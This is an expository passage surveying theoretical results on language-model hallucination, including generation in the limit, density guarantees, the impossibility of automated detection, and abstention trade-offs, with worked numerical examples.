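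Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a better method could avoid this. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if a collection isn't identifiable, no learner in a large class can eventually be able to output every unseen member of the target without also being able to output something false. Their proof shows that such a learner could be used to identify the target. Its possible outputs would eventually match the unseen part of the target exactly, so a program that can check whether a given string is among them could compare them with each candidate on more and more strings and settle on the first that agrees. A program can make this check for any model that writes one token at a time, including today's chatbots.

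They summarise the result by saying that a language model that generates with breadth must hallucinate. Both terms are defined very strictly. A model hallucinates if any of its possible outputs is false, even one with a probability of one in a trillion, and it lacks breadth if its possible outputs leave out a single truth. The result still holds if the learner may omit finitely many truths, at least when its set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing.

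Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, removed the restriction to a class of learners for one collection, which contains the set of all integers and, for each i, the set of integers from −i upwards. They consider what the learner would output if the examples stopped. It may make finitely many errors after that, but its outputs and the examples together must cover the target.

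The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner, if shown nothing more, would name only finitely many numbers below 0. It then shows −1 and continues until the learner would name only finitely many numbers below −1, and it repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. If the learner never reaches one of these points, it fails on the corresponding candidate. If it reaches them all, the target is the set of all integers, and at infinitely many moments the learner would have left out all but finitely many of the negative ones.

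A small change to the collection makes the task easy. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of all integers except i. A learner can ignore the examples and output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. It covers the whole target and makes at most one error, so full coverage in this looser sense is possible here even though no learner can identify the target.

Negative examples, meaning strings labelled as false, remove the obstacle for every countable collection. The learner can then use the first candidate that fits, because a candidate that is too large contains a false string, which the adversary will eventually show with its label. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a theoretical reason to train models on human feedback, which marks some outputs as bad. However, the theorem needs every string to be labelled eventually, and real feedback covers only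 finitely many outputs.

### How much a learner can cover

A learner that can't cover everything may still cover a lot. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the members of the target in a fixed order, for example by importance, and measured the share that the learner names before the adversary shows them. If D is the set of these members and K[n] is the first n members of the target K, the lower density is

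lim inf |D ∩ K[n]| / n as n → ∞,

which is roughly the share that the learner can keep up in the long run. The learner that names only powers of 10 has density zero. Kleinberg and Wei found a method that guarantees one eighth on every countable collection, with no errors from some point on. A few months later Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, raised the guarantee to one half and showed that nobody can improve on it.

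The upper limit exists only because the adversary names some truths before the learner can. Suppose the learner knows that the target is the even numbers. The adversary shows 2, the learner says 4, the adversary shows 6, the learner says 8, and each side ends up with half. The learner could have produced any of the numbers it missed. Cai and colleagues showed that a learner that makes random choices can guarantee a share of 1 − 1/e, about 63%, against an adversary that fixes the order of its examples in advance.

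They also gave a simpler method for reaching one half, a slight change to Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner. The learner still moves to later and smaller candidates, but it considers more of the list only after its current choice has gone unrefuted for an exponentially long time. While it waits, it names the smallest new members of that choice. Each example that refutes the choice still sets the learner back, but the number of these setbacks grows only like the logarithm of the numbers covered.

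None of this contradicts the negative results on full coverage. Those results are about whether the learner could cover everything that remains if the examples stopped, while density measures how much it covers over the whole game, so it can miss a fraction and still score well.

A set with high average density can also have large gaps. For example, removing the integers from 1,024 to 1,034, from 2,048 to 2,059 and so on from the positive integers leaves a set with density one, but its gaps get longer without limit. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, proved that on some countable collections every learner that eventually stops making errors must leave ever larger regions of the target almost empty. If nearby strings have similar meanings, this would be like a model that covers most subjects well but produces almost nothing about a few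 large ones.

### Errors that never stop

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem covers only countable collections. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang study uncountable collections and allow the learner to keep making errors forever, as long as the share of steps with an error stays low in the long run. This share depends on the order in which the adversary presents examples and is not a probability over users' questions.

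Their collection with an error rate of zero uses a tree in which every node has two children. A node at depth n holds n strings, and each candidate language consists of all the strings along one endless path down from the top. When the adversary shows one string from a node at depth 10, the learner knows that the other nine are also in the target, so it can safely output them until the adversary has shown them all. The learner then has to guess where the path goes next, and the adversary takes the other branch.

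This causes the learner to make one error per node. After 1,000 nodes, the adversary has shown 1 + 2 + ... + 1,000 = 500,500 strings and the learner has made 1,000 errors, an error rate of about 0.2%. The error rate approaches zero as this continues, although the learner never stops making errors.

The error rate stays high when the nodes are small. If every node holds two strings and has three children, the learner is safe after the first string of a node but has to guess after the second. The adversary can always continue to a child from which the learner has named nothing, so every learner errs on at least half of all steps, and a simple method errs on no more than half. With other node sizes, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang construct, for every β above 0 and up to 1, a collection on which the lowest error rate a learner can achieve is β.

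The extreme case is the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers. In another diagonal argument, the adversary starts with 1 and then always shows a number one larger than any that either side has named. If the learner says 2, the adversary shows 3, and if the learner then says 100, the adversary shows 101. The target is the set of numbers the adversary shows, and the learner never names any of them first.

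### Why the positive theorem and the diagonal proofs are compatible

Kalavasis and colleagues write that Xu and colleagues make their impossibility result much easier to prove by drawing the truth from an uncountable collection and treating a failure to identify it as hallucination. They are right about identification, since a model that answers every question correctly has in effect found the ground-truth function. But the collection doesn't have to be uncountable. The result depends on whether a program can list the possible truths, as Gold's theorem on functions does. Theorem 3 draws its truths from the computable functions, which are countable but which no program can list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner needs such a list to look up a candidate and check whether a string belongs to it.

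Angluin's condition explains why functions on such a list are so much easier to identify than languages in general. Two different functions give different answers to some question, so the question-and-answer pairs of one never all belong to the other. A wrong guess therefore can't contain every correct pair plus extra ones, and even the empty set works as a tell-tale.

Both theorems hold because the truths that diagonalization produces are not on the learner's list. Which theorem matters in practice depends on whether someone could give the learner a list that includes the actual truth. Suzuki and colleagues' objection to Gold applies here too.

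### Prompts, finite time and noisy data

The basic game has no prompts, so the learner picks its own subject. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their theorem to an adversary that also supplies a prompt, the beginning of each string the learner must produce. The theorem still holds if every candidate contains arbitrarily long continuations of every prompt. If a prompt only has to have one unseen true continuation, their proof requires a learner that can also answer certain harder questions about the candidates. Neither version covers a prompt that has no true continuation.

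The theory applies poorly to birthdays. If there were infinitely many people and each could have any birthday, there would be uncountably many possible sets of true statements. Whenever the learner stated a new person's birthday, the adversary could choose a different date for that person, so no fixed method could guarantee even one correct new birthday. With finitely many people, the examples would eventually include everyone, leaving no new birthdays to state.

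The theorem also doesn't limit, in general, how many examples the learner may need. When the list of candidates is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan can state in advance how many different examples are enough. For infinite lists, their learner may take arbitrarily long if the adversary chooses an awkward order. Charikar and Pabbaraju found another learner for which the number of examples needed depends on the target but not on the order. It has to know whether several candidates share infinitely many members, and they proved that checking individual strings can't replace this knowledge. Kalavasis and colleagues studied examples drawn at random and showed that the chance of ending up with a faulty generator can fall exponentially as the number of examples increases. The rate depends on the unknown distribution, so a developer can't use this result to calculate how many examples to collect.

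Kleinberg and Wei's work on partial enumeration shows that generation remains possible even if the adversary permanently hides part of the target, provided that it shows infinitely many members. If the examples have density α in the target, the learner can guarantee output of density at least α/2.

A single false example can make the target impossible to identify. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a collection in which each candidate contains every string except one. If one example may be false, the adversary can show every string, which fits every candidate equally well, so no learner can tell which candidate is the target. A generator that names each string at most once would still make at most one error in this collection. But the basic theorem assumes that every example is true, and a real model's training text contains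 many falsehoods. Kalavasis and colleagues don't count a model's repeating such a falsehood, for instance that the Earth is flat, as a hallucination.

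## Whether hallucinations can be detected automatically

A developer who can't stop a model from making false statements could have a second program look for them. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied whether such a program can exist, using a version of Gold and Angluin's game. They proved that a detector that sees only true statements can succeed exactly when a learner could identify the target language, which rules out many simple collections of languages. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, it can succeed on every countable collection. They interpret this as support for training models on human feedback, although the detector in the second theorem needs far more labels than any developer could collect.

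### The detection game

As before, the adversary picks a target language K from a list of candidates and reveals its members one at a time, possibly with repetitions. It also picks a set G, which stands for everything the language model can output. G can be any set of strings and doesn't have to be on the list.

After each example, the detector may ask whether each of finitely many strings is in G. It can also check whether a string belongs to a given candidate. It then outputs "clean" if it judges that every string in G is in K, and "hallucinates" otherwise. As in the earlier games, it gets no feedback, and it wins if all its verdicts are correct from some point on.

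Theorem 2.1 shows that a detector can succeed on a collection of languages if and only if a learner can identify the target language in the limit. The proof converts such a detector into such a learner, and vice versa.

Turning an identifier into a detector is the easy half. At step t, the detector takes the identifier's current guess and checks the first t strings in a fixed order. If any of them is in G but not in the guessed language, it outputs "hallucinates". Once the identifier has settled on K, the detector is always right about a G that contains no strings outside K. If G does contain such strings and the first is number 500, the detector outputs "hallucinates" at every step from 500 on, or from the step when the identifier settles, if that is later.

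For the other half, the identifier takes the first t candidates at step t and drops those that lack one of the examples. It then runs a copy of the detector on each remaining candidate, as if that candidate were a model's output set, and guesses the first one the detector labels "clean". Suppose K is number 12 on the list. An earlier candidate that lacks some member of K drops out when the adversary shows that member. An earlier candidate that contains all of K plus other strings fits every example, but the detector eventually outputs "hallucinates" for it because those other strings are outside K. From some step on, K always gets "clean", so the guess settles on number 12.

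Karbasi and colleagues put no limit on the detector's computing power. Their result depends only on what the detector sees, whereas Xu and colleagues' corollary on self-checking depends on the model being a program. A person who had seen only true statements would be in the same position as the detector, so "automated" in the title of Karbasi and colleagues' paper is a little misleading. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that generating only safe text is also at least as hard as identification.

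### A collection where detection works and one where it fails

If the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the detector can guess that K consists of the multiples of the examples' greatest common divisor. Suppose K is the even numbers, and there are two models to test. One outputs the multiples of 4, which are all even, and the other outputs the multiples of 3, some of which are odd.

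| Step | Example | Greatest common divisor so far | Verdict on the multiples of 4 | Verdict on the multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | Clean | Clean (wrong) |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | Clean | Clean (wrong) |
| 3 | 36 | 12 | Clean | Hallucinates |
| 4 | 18 | 6 | Hallucinates (wrong) | Hallucinates |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | Clean | Hallucinates |

At step 4 the detector wrongly flags 4, because 4 is not a multiple of 6. From step 5 on, the divisor stays at 2 and every answer is correct. The method works for every target in the collection, because if K is the set of multiples of i, the adversary must eventually show i.

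Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly use this same collection as an example on which no detector can succeed, though the error does not affect their theorem. The multiples of i have the tell-tale {i}, so the collection meets Angluin's condition, and the theorem implies that a detector exists. They later point out that the set of all positive integers fits any examples. This is true, but it is a problem only for a learner that waits for the examples to rule out every wrong candidate.

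Detection does fail on a collection that looks no harder. Let the candidates be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive integers, and let G be all positive integers. The adversary proceeds as follows:

1. Show 1 again and again until the detector outputs "hallucinates". It has to do so eventually, because K could be {1}.
2. Show 2, then keep repeating 1 and 2 until the detector outputs "hallucinates" again, as it must in case K is {1, 2}.
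3. Show 3, and carry on in the same way.

Every number eventually appears, so K is the set of all positive integers and G contains no hallucinations, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms. A detector that never raises the alarm at some stage, say when it keeps seeing only the numbers 1 to 40, is wrong forever if K is {1, ..., 40}.

The adversary can also wait at each stage until 99% of all verdicts so far are wrong, so tolerating endless errors at a low rate, as *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* does for generators, wouldn't help. The problem arises only because the set of all positive integers is one of the candidates for K. Without it, the detector could guess that K runs from 1 to the largest number seen so far, and it would soon be right.

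### What labelled falsehoods add

In the second version of the game, the adversary shows every string, true or false, with a correct label. The detector outputs "clean" until the adversary shows a string in G that is labelled false, and "hallucinates" from then on. If G is clean, the detector never switches. If G contains a false string, the adversary must eventually show it, and this completes the proof of Theorem 2.3.

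The method doesn't use the list of candidates, so it also works for uncountable collections. It doesn't use the labels on true statements either, and it learns nothing that it could apply to new statements, so in effect it only records errors that experts have already found. If a model outputs a million birthdays and one is wrong, the verdict stays "clean" until an expert labels that birthday.

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that negative examples are "fundamentally necessary" for detection, and that their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that training, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the model is adjusted to produce more of what they prefer. The theorem supports the more modest claim that false examples can carry information that true ones can't. In the collection on which the detector failed, a single label marking 41 as false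 would settle the question.

The step from there to human feedback is much weaker. Real feedback is valuable for what it teaches the model about answers that nobody has labelled, which the theorem doesn't address. The method is also fragile, because the detector outputs "hallucinates" forever if an expert mislabels one true statement in G as false. Karbasi and colleagues leave open both detection with noisy labels and how many negative examples a detector needs. And when people compare two answers, they don't label either as false, so one wrong birthday may win over another because it looks better.

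Calling negative examples "necessary" is also too strong. A detector can work without them on any collection that meets Angluin's condition, and it could get extra information other than labels. Li and colleagues, for instance, mention a 2026 result in which a learner also sees traces of the computation by which a machine accepts each string. The traces let it identify languages that it couldn't identify from examples alone. This applies to detection because an identifier can always be used as a detector.

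### Pairs without labels

Li and colleagues study an intermediate signal, in which the learner sees pairs of strings, one true and one false, without being told which is which. Depending on the collection, this can be worse or better than seeing only true statements.

Suppose two witnesses contradict each other on every point, and one always tells the truth while the other always lies. A detector that sees only their paired statements can't work out who is lying, so it can't tell whether a model that repeats the first witness hallucinates. If the detector also knew that one of the statements was true, it could identify the liar.

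In the earlier collection, where each candidate contains every string except one, a single false example can prevent identification. With pairs, the false string appears in every correct pair. If it is string 5, the correct pairs might be {5, 1}, {5, 2} and {5, 8}, while a mistaken pair like {3, 4} lacks 5. The learner can find the false string by counting, for each string, how many pairs lack it. This works for any finite number of mistaken pairs.

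If the number of mistaken pairs may grow without limit, however slowly, the adversary can make any two candidates look the same. Human labellers who get one pair in a hundred wrong would eventually exceed any finite limit on mistakes, although they presumably don't choose their mistakes to cause as much confusion as possible.

### Whole output sets and single answers

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their impossibility result should carry over to practice, because the game is easier than real detection in several ways. The examples contain no errors, the detector has unlimited time, and there are no prompts. They also report that the results still hold when the examples come at random instead of from an adversary. But the game is harder than real detection in an important way, because the detector must judge everything the model could ever output.

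A verdict on whether a chatbot hallucinates is nearly worthless if the chatbot picks its words at random, because it could then produce almost any text up to its length limit. If all those texts count as its output, the correct verdict is always "hallucinates", so no detector is needed.

Users mostly want to know whether one particular answer is true. A detector given only true examples can determine this in the limit for every collection, by outputting "false" until the statement appears among the examples and "true" from then on. The same approach works for any finite output set, including all replies of up to 10,000 tokens, so the impossibility theorem applies only to infinite output sets.

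This one-answer detector would be useless because it rejects every true statement it hasn't seen yet, but it meets the same standard of success as the detectors in the theorems. A detector can be right in the limit and still be wrong for the next billion years, so neither the negative theorem nor the positive one establishes how well a detector would do after a million examples.

The paper leaves open whether a detector could do the easier task of deciding whether the share of falsehoods exceeds some threshold. This would help on some collections. For example, exact detection is impossible on the earlier collection of all integers and, for each integer i, all integers except i, because no learner can identify the target. But an infinite output set contains at most one false integer, so the share of falsehoods is always zero. A threshold doesn't help on the collection where the detector above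 failed. Nearly all of G is false if K is {1, ..., 40}, and none of it is false if K is all positive integers, so the adversary can use the same strategy.

### Domains with a mechanical checker

The basic problem in detecting hallucinations is that K is unknown to the detector. Formal mathematics avoids this problem because a program can check directly whether a proof is valid. In Lean, for example, proofs are written in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to verify every step. The kernel can check a single proof right away, without any labelled examples.

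Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, used Lean to formalize results from 30 papers on language generation in the limit, the theory that Karbasi and colleagues build on. Of the 405 claims they recorded, 14 were inconsistent or contradicted as stated. They also found a gap in a published proof by Charikar and Pabbaraju. The proof uses a procedure that stores, for each language, a group of languages that includes it and whose overlap is finite and as large as possible. It assumes that the stored group remains the best choice as the procedure considers more languages. But if the first two languages have nothing in common, the procedure stores an empty group for the first one and never updates it. Li and Zhang repaired the proof with a weaker assumption, without changing the theorem.

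They then asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to prove five unpublished theorems in Lean. Given only basic definitions, it produced a proof that the kernel accepted in 48 of 100 runs. With access to the library, it succeeded in 79 of 100. Although the model often failed, the kernel's check made clear which proofs could be trusted.

The kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, so Li and Zhang had people audit the translations. A checker also can't settle every mathematical question, since a statement without a proof may still be true. No kernel can check the answers to most questions people ask chatbots, such as when somebody was born.

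### How well detectors do in practice

Without a mechanical checker, detectors rely on indirect signs. Some ask the model the same question several times and treat differing answers as a warning. This method would have caught DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai, but it can't catch a wrong date that the model has learned and gives every time. Others look for patterns in the model's internal activity, or ask another language model to judge the answer.

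Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six sets of detection metrics on four datasets, using the output of 37 language models. The metrics often disagreed with human judgments. Using GPT-4 as the judge gave the best results overall. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may well do better.

Detectors based on a model's internal activity can score well because of spurious correlations in the test data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined leading detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the hallucinations. They found that the detectors owed much of their success to such a correlation. For example, if one type of task produced most of the false answers, a detector could score well by recognizing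 the task. After the researchers controlled for the correlation, the leading detectors did no better than linear probes, which simply add up weighted measurements of the model's activity and compare the total with a threshold.

On data unlike the training data, all the methods analyzed performed close to random. Linear probes learn from answers labelled true or false, so having negative examples isn't enough to make a detector generalize. The positive theorem avoids this problem only because its labels eventually cover everything. The problem may not be permanent, though. According to The Decoder's *When language models hallucinate they leave spilled energy in their own math*, researchers at Sapienza University of Rome have developed a detector that needs no training and generalizes better than earlier ones.

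Another approach is to limit how often detectors raise false alarms. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine several detectors' scores using conformal p-values. A conformal p-value usually measures how suspicious a new answer looks compared with answers known to be correct. If 3 of 99 correct answers look at least as suspicious as the new one, its p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. A detector that flags answers with p-values of 0.05 or less will flag at most about 5% of correct answers, if they resemble the ones used for comparison.

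Even when a detector catches most false answers, many of the answers it flags can be true. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are false, and the detector flags 80% of the false answers and 5% of the true ones. It would then flag 32 false answers and 48 true ones. A user who discarded every flagged answer would lose more true answers than false ones, and 8 false answers would remain.

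## Whether saying "I don't know" escapes the proofs

A model that abstains produces no false answer for a detector to catch. Suppose a model outputs "I don't know" when someone asks whether a shark is a fish or a mammal. The diagonal construction then sets the correct answer to something else, such as "Fish". The model's answer still counts as a hallucination under the definition of Xu and colleagues, even though it states nothing false about sharks.

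A model can also answer "I don't know" to avoid being wrong about the trick program, which uses a copy of the model to predict what the program will print and then prints something else. But the model then leaves an easy question unanswered, since anyone can find out what the program prints by running it. Most of the dispute is about how many questions a model has to leave unanswered to avoid false statements.

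OpenAI's statement that hallucinations are not inevitable relies on the fact that a model can
output "I don't know". In the preprint behind it, Kalai and colleagues describe a model that consists of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer arithmetic problems, such as 3 + 8, and questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. If the database is correct, the model never makes a false statement. The example refutes the claim that every possible model hallucinates in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that a chatbot with anything like ChatGPT's range could avoid hallucinating.

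### Why models guess anyway

Models could abstain more often than they do. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know".

Under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. At least one answer has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model would earn about ten points on average by guessing and none by abstaining.

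Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each reply from 1 to 10, and its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better when the search finds nothing.

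They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the model should abstain. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 points for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) The paper's journal version, as Georgia Tech reports, proposes "open rubrics", which state clearly how a test will score each response.

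The proof shows which response scores best on a test, but how strongly test scores influence what developers train their models to do is an empirical question. If Kalai and colleagues are right about that too, much of the guessing comes from choices that test designers and developers could change.

### Four yes-or-no questions

Xu and colleagues address abstention in a side note. They limit their conclusion to "useful" models, meaning models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. Such a model may refuse any number of questions first. Once it answers an unseen question, diagonalization can make that answer wrong, so the model "will hallucinate in some formal world".

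Whether this is a good reply depends on which worlds are still possible after training. Suppose there are only four questions, each with the answer Y or N, and the learner knows that the true world is one of four candidates. In training, it sees that the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both Y.

| Candidate truth | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Still possible after Y, Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
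| YYNN | Y | Y | N | N | Yes |
| YYNY | Y | Y | N | Y | Yes |
| NYYN | N | Y | Y | N | No |
| YNNY | Y | N | N | Y | No |

The answer to question 3 is N in both remaining candidates, so the learner can safely give that answer without having seen it. The candidates differ on question 4, so the learner abstains there. This learner is useful in the sense of Xu and colleagues, but it never errs, whichever candidate is true. N would be the wrong answer to question 3 in a formal world such as YYYN, but that world isn't on the list.

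Now suppose that all 16 combinations of Y and N are possible. If the first two answers are Y, four combinations remain: YYNN, YYNY, YYYN and YYYY. They split evenly on question 3 and on question 4, so the learner has to abstain on both. Seeing the answer to question 3 wouldn't help with question 4.

Xu and colleagues' setting is like the second case. Any computable function could be the truth, and finitely many examples never settle a new question, because for every possible answer, some program stores the examples in a table and gives that answer to the new question. A model that must avoid errors under every computable truth can therefore only repeat its training data and must abstain on everything else, so their remark is correct.

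The learner in the first case is guaranteed to avoid errors only if its list contains the truth. If the truth is instead YYYN, it will answer N to question 3 and be wrong, with no sign of the error. For some subjects a good list is available. A calculator can give sums that nobody has asked for before because there is only one candidate for what addition is. For a stranger's birthday, every date is possible, so a careful model would abstain. For most of what people ask chatbots, nobody can write down a list that is sure to contain the truth.

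### What it costs never to be wrong

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies this rule using a learner that receives questions one at a time and either answers or abstains. The learner sees the correct answer after each abstention. In the simplest version, it must never answer wrongly and can abstain only a limited number of times.

One of their methods is the rule from the example, under which the learner answers if all the remaining candidates agree and abstains otherwise. It abstains only when candidates disagree, so the correct answer then rules out at least one of them. With N candidates, the learner therefore abstains at most N − 1 times. If it starts with four candidates and faces the four questions above in order, it abstains on questions 1, 2 and 4, which is the maximum of three.

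A good list can prevent many abstentions. In another of their examples, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other regular is there to stop him. The owner wants to predict fights from who is at the bar. With 20 regulars there are 1,048,576 possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the owner needs to abstain at most 379 times.

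In other cases, never being wrong can require abstaining on almost every question. Suppose a safe has 20 switches and only one of their 1,048,576 settings opens it. A learner that must never be wrong can't rule out any setting it hasn't seen, so it may have to abstain 1,048,575 times. With n switches the worst case is 2ⁿ − 1, the figure that *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives for this kind of search. A learner that may be wrong once can answer "It stays shut" until it makes its single mistake on the setting that opens the safe. After that, it can answer correctly for every setting.

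*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites a general version of this trade-off. A learner with N candidates that may make up to k mistakes needs at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. With a million candidates, that gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

When the questions are yes-or-no and one mistake is allowed, the learner gives the majority's answer if fewer than 1,000 candidates disagree with it. Otherwise it abstains. The correct answer then rules out at least 1,000 candidates, so the learner can abstain this way at most 1,000 times. If an answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 candidates remain. The learner then switches to the cautious rule and abstains fewer than 1,000 more times.

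These counts assume that the questions come in the worst possible order. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, consider questions drawn at random. The learner studies m examples, then answers or abstains on new questions from the same distribution. They proved that no rule with guaranteed zero error has higher coverage than answering only when all remaining candidates agree. If two candidates disagree, either could be the truth, so any answer risks an error.

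With a finite list of candidates, the share of questions on which the learner abstains falls at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of examples, apart from a small chance of unlucky examples. With an infinite list, coverage (the share of questions it answers) can stay at zero. Suppose the questions are points on a circle, and the correct answer is blue on one side of some straight line and red on the other. If every example is blue, the line may miss the circle, or it may cut off a tiny arc around any point the learner hasn't seen. The learner therefore has to abstain on every new point, however many examples it has. Coverage depends heavily on where the points lie. If they come from a few bell-shaped clouds instead of a circle, it approaches 100% as the examples accumulate.

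### Imamura's trade-off between soundness and coverage

In these examples the learner abstains because it lacks information. Imamura shows that abstaining also has a drawback when no information is hidden from the system and its only limit is what a program can compute.

The questions have the form "Is x in the set S?", and the system always stops with Yes, No or Abstain. The system is sound if every Yes or No it gives is correct. It covers a set of questions if it answers Yes or No to each of them. A system that always abstains is sound but covers nothing, so Imamura asks how much a sound system can cover.

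The answer uses pairs of sets that no program can tell apart. Let A and B be sets with no members in common. A set S separates A from B if it contains everything in A and nothing in B. For example, the even numbers separate {2, 4} from {3, 7}. A and B are computably inseparable if no such S is computable, meaning no program can determine for every x whether x is in S.

In a standard example, A contains the programs that print "Yes" when given their own text, and B contains those that print "No". Suppose a program H always stops and sorts every program into one of two boxes, with all of A in the left box and all of B in the right one. Now write a program D that takes the text of any program, runs H on it, and prints "No" if H puts it in the left box and "Yes" if H puts it in the right one. If H puts D in the left box, D prints "No" when given its own text, but that puts it in B, so it belongs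 in the right box. If H puts D in the right box, D prints "Yes" and belongs in the left. So H can't exist, even though it may put programs that print neither word in either box, because D always prints one of the two.

By Imamura's separator lemma, if a system answers Yes to everything in A and No to everything in B, then the set of all questions to which it answers Yes separates A from B, even if it abstains on other questions. Suppose A is {1, 3} and B is {2, 6}, and the system answers Yes to 1, 3 and 5, answers No to 2 and 6, and abstains on 4. Its Yes answers form the set {1, 3, 5}, which contains all of A and none of B.

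The trade-off theorem follows almost immediately. Take a computably inseparable pair of computably enumerable sets A and B, and let S be a set that contains all of A and none of B, such as everything outside B. No program can decide membership in S. No computable system that always stops can be sound about S and also cover both A and B. If it did both, it would answer Yes on all of A and No on all of B, so its Yes answers would form a computable set separating A from B, which contradicts their inseparability.

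Mathematical proof provides a natural example. Take a consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, such as ZFC if it is consistent. Let A be the sentences provable from the axioms and B the sentences refutable from them. A program can list both sets by working through all possible proofs, and consistency ensures that no sentence is in both. Raymond Smullyan's 1958 work covers their inseparability. To see why it holds, consider the sentence "D prints 'Yes' when given its own text". If D prints "Yes", a step-by-step record of the run proves the sentence, and if D prints "No", the record refutes it. A program that separated provable from refutable sentences could therefore do H's task, which is impossible.

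Imamura's result applies to sentences that have a finite proof or refutation. A system that never answers wrongly has to abstain on some of these, however freely it also abstains on sentences that the axioms leave open. Gödel's theorem concerns the open sentences, and a model could reasonably abstain on those.

It has to do so infinitely often, because otherwise we could add the missing answers in a finite table. The theorem doesn't determine how common these cases are, and they could be extremely rare among the sentences mathematicians care about. Some theories avoid the problem entirely. Imamura's examples are Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, and the first-order theory of real closed fields, which covers the algebra of the real numbers. In both, an algorithm can correctly answer every question that the axioms settle, though Imamura adds that this doesn't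 mean an actual language model would.

Imamura's contribution is to put the question in terms of coverage, which the proofs about forced answers leave out. Imamura doesn't claim a new theorem of computability theory.

### Programs that may run forever

The trade-off theorem requires the system to stop on every question. Without that requirement, a simple program does what the theorem rules out. It goes through all possible proofs in order and outputs Yes if it finds a proof of the given sentence, or No if it finds a refutation. Its answers are always right, and it answers for every sentence that the axioms settle, but it runs forever on the rest.

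Running forever differs from saying "I don't know" because a user who has waited a year can't tell whether the answer will come tomorrow or never. Imamura therefore treats abstention as an output that the user can see, and treats running forever separately.

Letting a program run forever also doesn't help at higher levels. Imamura's theorem has a version for machines with an oracle for the halting problem, about harder pairs of sets that even these machines can't separate. An ordinary program that may run forever can't cover such a pair without errors. If it could, a machine with the oracle could separate the pair by first checking whether the program would stop, then running it if it would and abstaining if it wouldn't.

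In practice, a system needs a time limit. If the proof search gives up after a trillion steps and outputs "I don't know", it always stops, so the theorem applies and the search will miss some provable sentences. Giving longer sentences more time doesn't solve this. For any time limit that a program can calculate from the sentence, some provable or refutable sentences need a longer search than the limit allows.

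Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, show that a time limit can make a system miss something others can easily work out. Suppose a checker either determines whether a given program will stop within T steps or abstains. A program W runs the checker on W. If the checker outputs "It won't stop in time", W stops at once. Otherwise W loops forever.

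If the checker outputs "It won't stop in time" with a few steps to spare, W stops in time and the checker is wrong. If it outputs "It will stop in time", W loops forever and the checker is wrong again. An accurate checker that takes clearly fewer than T steps therefore has to abstain, and W then loops forever, so the correct answer is that W won't stop in time. Anyone who believes the checker is accurate can work this out in a paragraph, even if T is a trillion.

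### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan's main theorem removes the time limit. It is about three properties, each of which they define strictly:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may abstain.
- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

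The theorem is that no system has all three. The proof uses a program G, which takes a program P and a record of the system's work as input. G checks whether the record is of a genuine run in which the system judged that P always stops. If not, G stops. If so, G runs P on the same input and outputs something different from P's output.

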